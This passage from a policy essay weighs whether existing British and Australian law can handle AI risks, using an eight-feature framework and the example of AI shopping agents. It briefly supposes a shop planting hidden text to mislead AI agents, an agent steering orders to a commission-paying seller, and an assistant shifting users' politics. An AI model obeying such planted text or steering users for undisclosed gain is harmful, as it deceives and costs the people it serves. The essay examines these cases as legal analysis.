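
The government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that international principles should come before a British AI bill. He hopes the G20 countries will agree on them in November 2027. He also acknowledged that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, does not fully address the challenges of AI. British ministers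 therefore no longer really claim that existing law is enough, but they want to wait for other countries before adding to it. In the meantime, people in Britain have the same protection as if ministers thought existing law was enough.

### Australia drops its guardrails

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing and human oversight, while departments reviewed the existing laws they were responsible for. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended that ministers pause the guardrails until those reviews were complete. The Treasury spent about a year checking the Australian Consumer Law against AI products and concluded in October 2025 that the law's general principles could handle them. It suggested clarifying smaller points, such as when software counts as goods.

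The government went further and dropped them in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. Established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. According to the law firm Maddocks, the government reasoned that existing frameworks are "largely technology-neutral and therefore fit-for-purpose". This infers that the laws are sufficient from the claim that they cover AI, without further argument. The Treasury's review is much better evidence for sufficiency, but it dealt with only one area of law.

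The Plan does allow for targeted reforms as new risks appear. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, the legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision a "major reversal". The ADM+S Centre's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* objects that many reforms have stalled or are only partly complete, so courts, agencies and businesses must work out how to "retrofit old laws". If the case for relying on existing law includes targeted reforms, it depends on those reforms being made.

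### Eight features

The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses distinguishes four problems that new technology causes for law: a possible need for new rules, uncertainty about how old rules apply, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules that have become obsolete. Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard add the question of which institution should settle such problems. These categories describe the state of the law, but an official deciding whether a particular risk needs a new rule also needs to know which features of the risk to look for.

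The eight features below draw on that scholarship and on the reviews. Each defeats one of the first four premises behind the sufficiency claim, which concern reach, standard, proof and remedy. The fifth premise, cost, depends on the proposed rule as well as on the risk, so a feature of the risk alone cannot defeat it.

| Feature of the risk | Premise it defeats | Question that reveals it | Least repair |
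|---|---|---|---|
| No one holds the duty | Reach | Can a lawyer name the person who broke a rule? | Put the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply |
| The rule presumes a human decision-maker | Standard | Does the rule depend on what someone knew, intended or read? | Amend it to say whose knowledge counts |
| The harm is to no protected interest | Reach | Would the conduct be lawful even if the firm admitted everything? | Create a narrow right, or decide openly to tolerate the harm |
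| The cause is hidden | Proof | Would the victim know that an AI system was involved? | Require notice, and records she can obtain |
| The harm is irreversible | Remedy | Could a court order restore what she lost? | Require a check before the step that nobody can undo |
| The harm arises from many lawful acts together | Standard | Would it remain if every firm obeyed the law? | Let one authority watch the total and limit it |
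| The risk falls between regulators | Proof | Does each regulator say the case belongs to another? | Name a lead regulator |
| The harm outruns enforcement | Remedy | How much harm builds up before anyone can act? | Allow an authority to pause the system while it investigates |

*No one holds the duty* when the rules that might apply don't bind anyone who could prevent the harm. Suppose a debt charity builds a chatbot on a large company's AI model. The charity has duties to its clients but can't examine the model. The company can examine it but may owe the clients nothing. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend placing responsibility on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but warn that rules become less precise the further they apply from the final use. The company doesn't know that anyone is using its model for debt advice, so it may be best placed to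 test the model for general faults, while the charity checks the advice.

*The rule presumes a human decision-maker* when its drafters assumed that a person would know, intend or read something. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at the Quoine cryptocurrency exchange led two computer programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine argued before Singapore's highest court that the trades were void because B2C2 must have known that the price was a mistake. Since no person had been watching, the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known, and let the trades stand. This worked because the program only followed his instructions. With a modern AI agent, nobody may have thought about the prices it would accept, so a court would have to look for someone else's knowledge.

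*The harm is to no protected interest.* The law doesn't treat some losses as injuries. British law protects people's bodies, property and reputations, but it gives them no general right not to have their political opinions shifted, as happens in the assistant scenario. Legislators may have been wise not to create one, since it would threaten ordinary campaigning. Existing law will not control a risk with this feature, but that doesn't show whether it should.

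*The cause is hidden* when the victim can't see what harmed her. The Public Law Project's *AI white paper consultation response* (2023), from a British legal charity, points out that people who don't know AI played a part in a decision can't consider contesting it on that basis. The borrowers whom a bank's screening tool wrongly refused were in this position. A duty to tell them would be a very small change to the law, but it would help only if they could also get the records.

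*The harm is irreversible* when neither money nor a court order can undo it. Even a small harm can be irreversible. A leak of one person's face scans is permanent, whereas a billing error that affects a million people is easy to correct. A developer that publishes an *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download and run, cannot recall the copies, so the business committee listed irreversible release as a separate gap. The smallest legal fix would be to require a safety check before such models are published. It would not have to cover models that the developer runs on its own computers and can withdraw.

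*Some harms arise from many lawful acts together* and would remain even if everybody complied with the law. For example, twenty careful investment firms could cause a price crash by selling at once. A regulator that punishes individual breaches would find none in such a case.

*The risk falls between regulators* when several authorities each see part of it. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly. The Ada Lovelace Institute said in evidence to MPs and peers that education regulators have no explicit power over the technology that schools use. In other cases, responsibility is split. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a company that uses AI to charge customers different prices for the same product, which can raise problems of privacy, cost and discrimination at the same time. In Britain, three different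 authorities handle those problems, and each might think its part too minor to pursue. The human rights committee wants a new regulator to solve this. Lord Harper objects, which is reasonable where the existing authorities could agree that one of them will lead.

Existing law handles a risk badly when harm builds up much faster than an authority can stop it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, is an example, though it used simple arithmetic and not AI. To check whether people had received too much in benefits, the government's system spread their yearly income evenly over the year. This wrongly made it look as if people with irregular work had earned money while claiming. The scheme was unlawful from the start, but officials did not stop relying on the averages until November 2019. The following year the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million. Existing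 law covered the scheme and eventually ended it, but only after the system had been sending out demands for more than three years.

### Agents that shop for people

The list should also help with a risk that has produced few court cases. Suppose a customer in Britain asks an AI agent to buy a particular dishwasher and have it delivered by Friday. The agent orders one for £389 from a shop that pays the agent's developer a commission. Another shop sells the same model for £349 and could also have delivered it on time.

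Much of existing law would work well if an AI agent ordered a shopper the wrong dishwasher. Nearly every American state has adopted a 1999 model law under which two programs can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. An English court would probably treat the order as the shopper's own, because she chose to let the agent act for her. The shop would have to put right a faulty dishwasher, and she could usually cancel the order for a working one within 14 days, as with other online purchases. The main exceptions to this right include hotel bookings for particular dates. Most of the agent's plain mistakes could therefore be reversed without a new law.

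Going by the list, rules that presume a human buyer will probably cause trouble too. A British shop's website must label its order button to make clear that clicking means paying, or the buyer isn't bound. When an AI agent clicks, the shop has obeyed the rule but nobody has read the label. A dishonest shop could also hide text on its page telling AI agents that every rival dishwasher is a fire risk. British law forbids practices that mislead the average consumer into a purchase, but no consumer would see this text. A court might well decide that deceiving a consumer's agent amounts to deceiving the consumer, or Parliament could settle the question by adding a sentence to the Act.

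It is also unclear whether anyone has a duty to put a customer's interests first when she buys through an AI shopping agent. A human agent who negotiates a purchase for someone must not take secret payments from the seller. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), the UK Supreme Court ruled that a €10 million commission belonged to the buyers of a Monte Carlo hotel, because their agent had taken it from the seller without properly telling them. But in August 2025 the same court held that car dealers who took commission for arranging loans owed their customers no such loyalty, since the dealers were pursuing their own interests. Developers of shopping agents will argue that they are like the car dealers, and customers will argue that they were promised an agent. Legislators or judges could settle the question by making any company that offers to buy on a customer's behalf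 owe her the duties of a human agent.

Even with a clear duty, she would probably never find out that she had paid £40 too much, because the cause is hidden. The list therefore implies that there will be very few lawsuits over biased agents, even if the bias is common. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law in Britain, could test this prediction without a new statute by sending an agent a thousand test orders and counting how often it chose a shop that paid commission over a cheaper one. If the tests found no bias, the prediction would be wrong, and the case for a duty to keep records would be much weaker.

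The harm could also grow quickly. If half a million agents each placed one order a week that cost £4 too much, customers would lose £2 million a week, or £104 million a year. But the developer would have a record of every order, so a regulator could make it repay each customer exactly what they lost. Speed matters much less when harm can be traced and reversed, though it would matter more if the agents were booking non-refundable holidays.

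If the customer's agent also arranged credit for the dishwasher, one regulator might be responsible for the sales practice, another for the loan and a third for her personal data. Each has strong powers, so it should be enough for them to agree on which one leads. The last feature, harm from many lawful acts combined, would appear only if agents became popular enough to send most customers to the same few shops.

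Most of the repairs are therefore small amendments and tests, and none involves licensing shopping agents. The human rights committee would probably agree, since *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee gives shopping as an example of a low-risk use that should have lighter requirements. But "shopping" is a poor definition of this category, because an agent that orders a customer's soap could also sign her up to a two-year phone contract.

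### The objection that every law has gaps

Someone who thinks existing law is enough could object that a kitchen knife has at least two of these features. A stabbing can be irreversible, the police usually arrive afterwards, and the maker owes the victim nothing. Yet Britain does little to regulate kitchen knives beyond banning their sale to under-18s. No law is perfectly enforced, so a critic can find a gap in any of them.

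Arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose an official tests a harmless product, and each of the eight questions has a 20 percent chance of wrongly raising an alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 percent. Counting features is therefore a bad way to decide whether to legislate. A feature shows a weakness in the argument that existing law is enough, but an official still has to estimate how much harm existing law fails to prevent and whether fixing the law is worth the cost.

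It also helps to compare each risk with the same activity before AI. A friend can also push someone towards intolerant politics, and the law offers no more protection against the friend than against the assistant. That weakens the claim that the assistant scenario reveals a gap in AI law. The comparison is inexact because a popular assistant could push millions of people in the same direction, far more than a friend could.

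The comparison with human buyers partly favours shopping agents. A human buyer who steers purchases to shops that pay him commission may leave no record of the cheaper offers he ignored. An agent can record every offer it considers, so a rule requiring developers to save those records could make disloyalty easier to prove than it is with people.

But a comparison with the past also treats the old gaps as acceptable. Job applicants had trouble proving that a human manager had rejected them unfairly long before AWO's lawyers looked at software. Anyone who thinks that was wrong has a good argument for changing employment law, and the change should cover decisions made by managers as well as by software.
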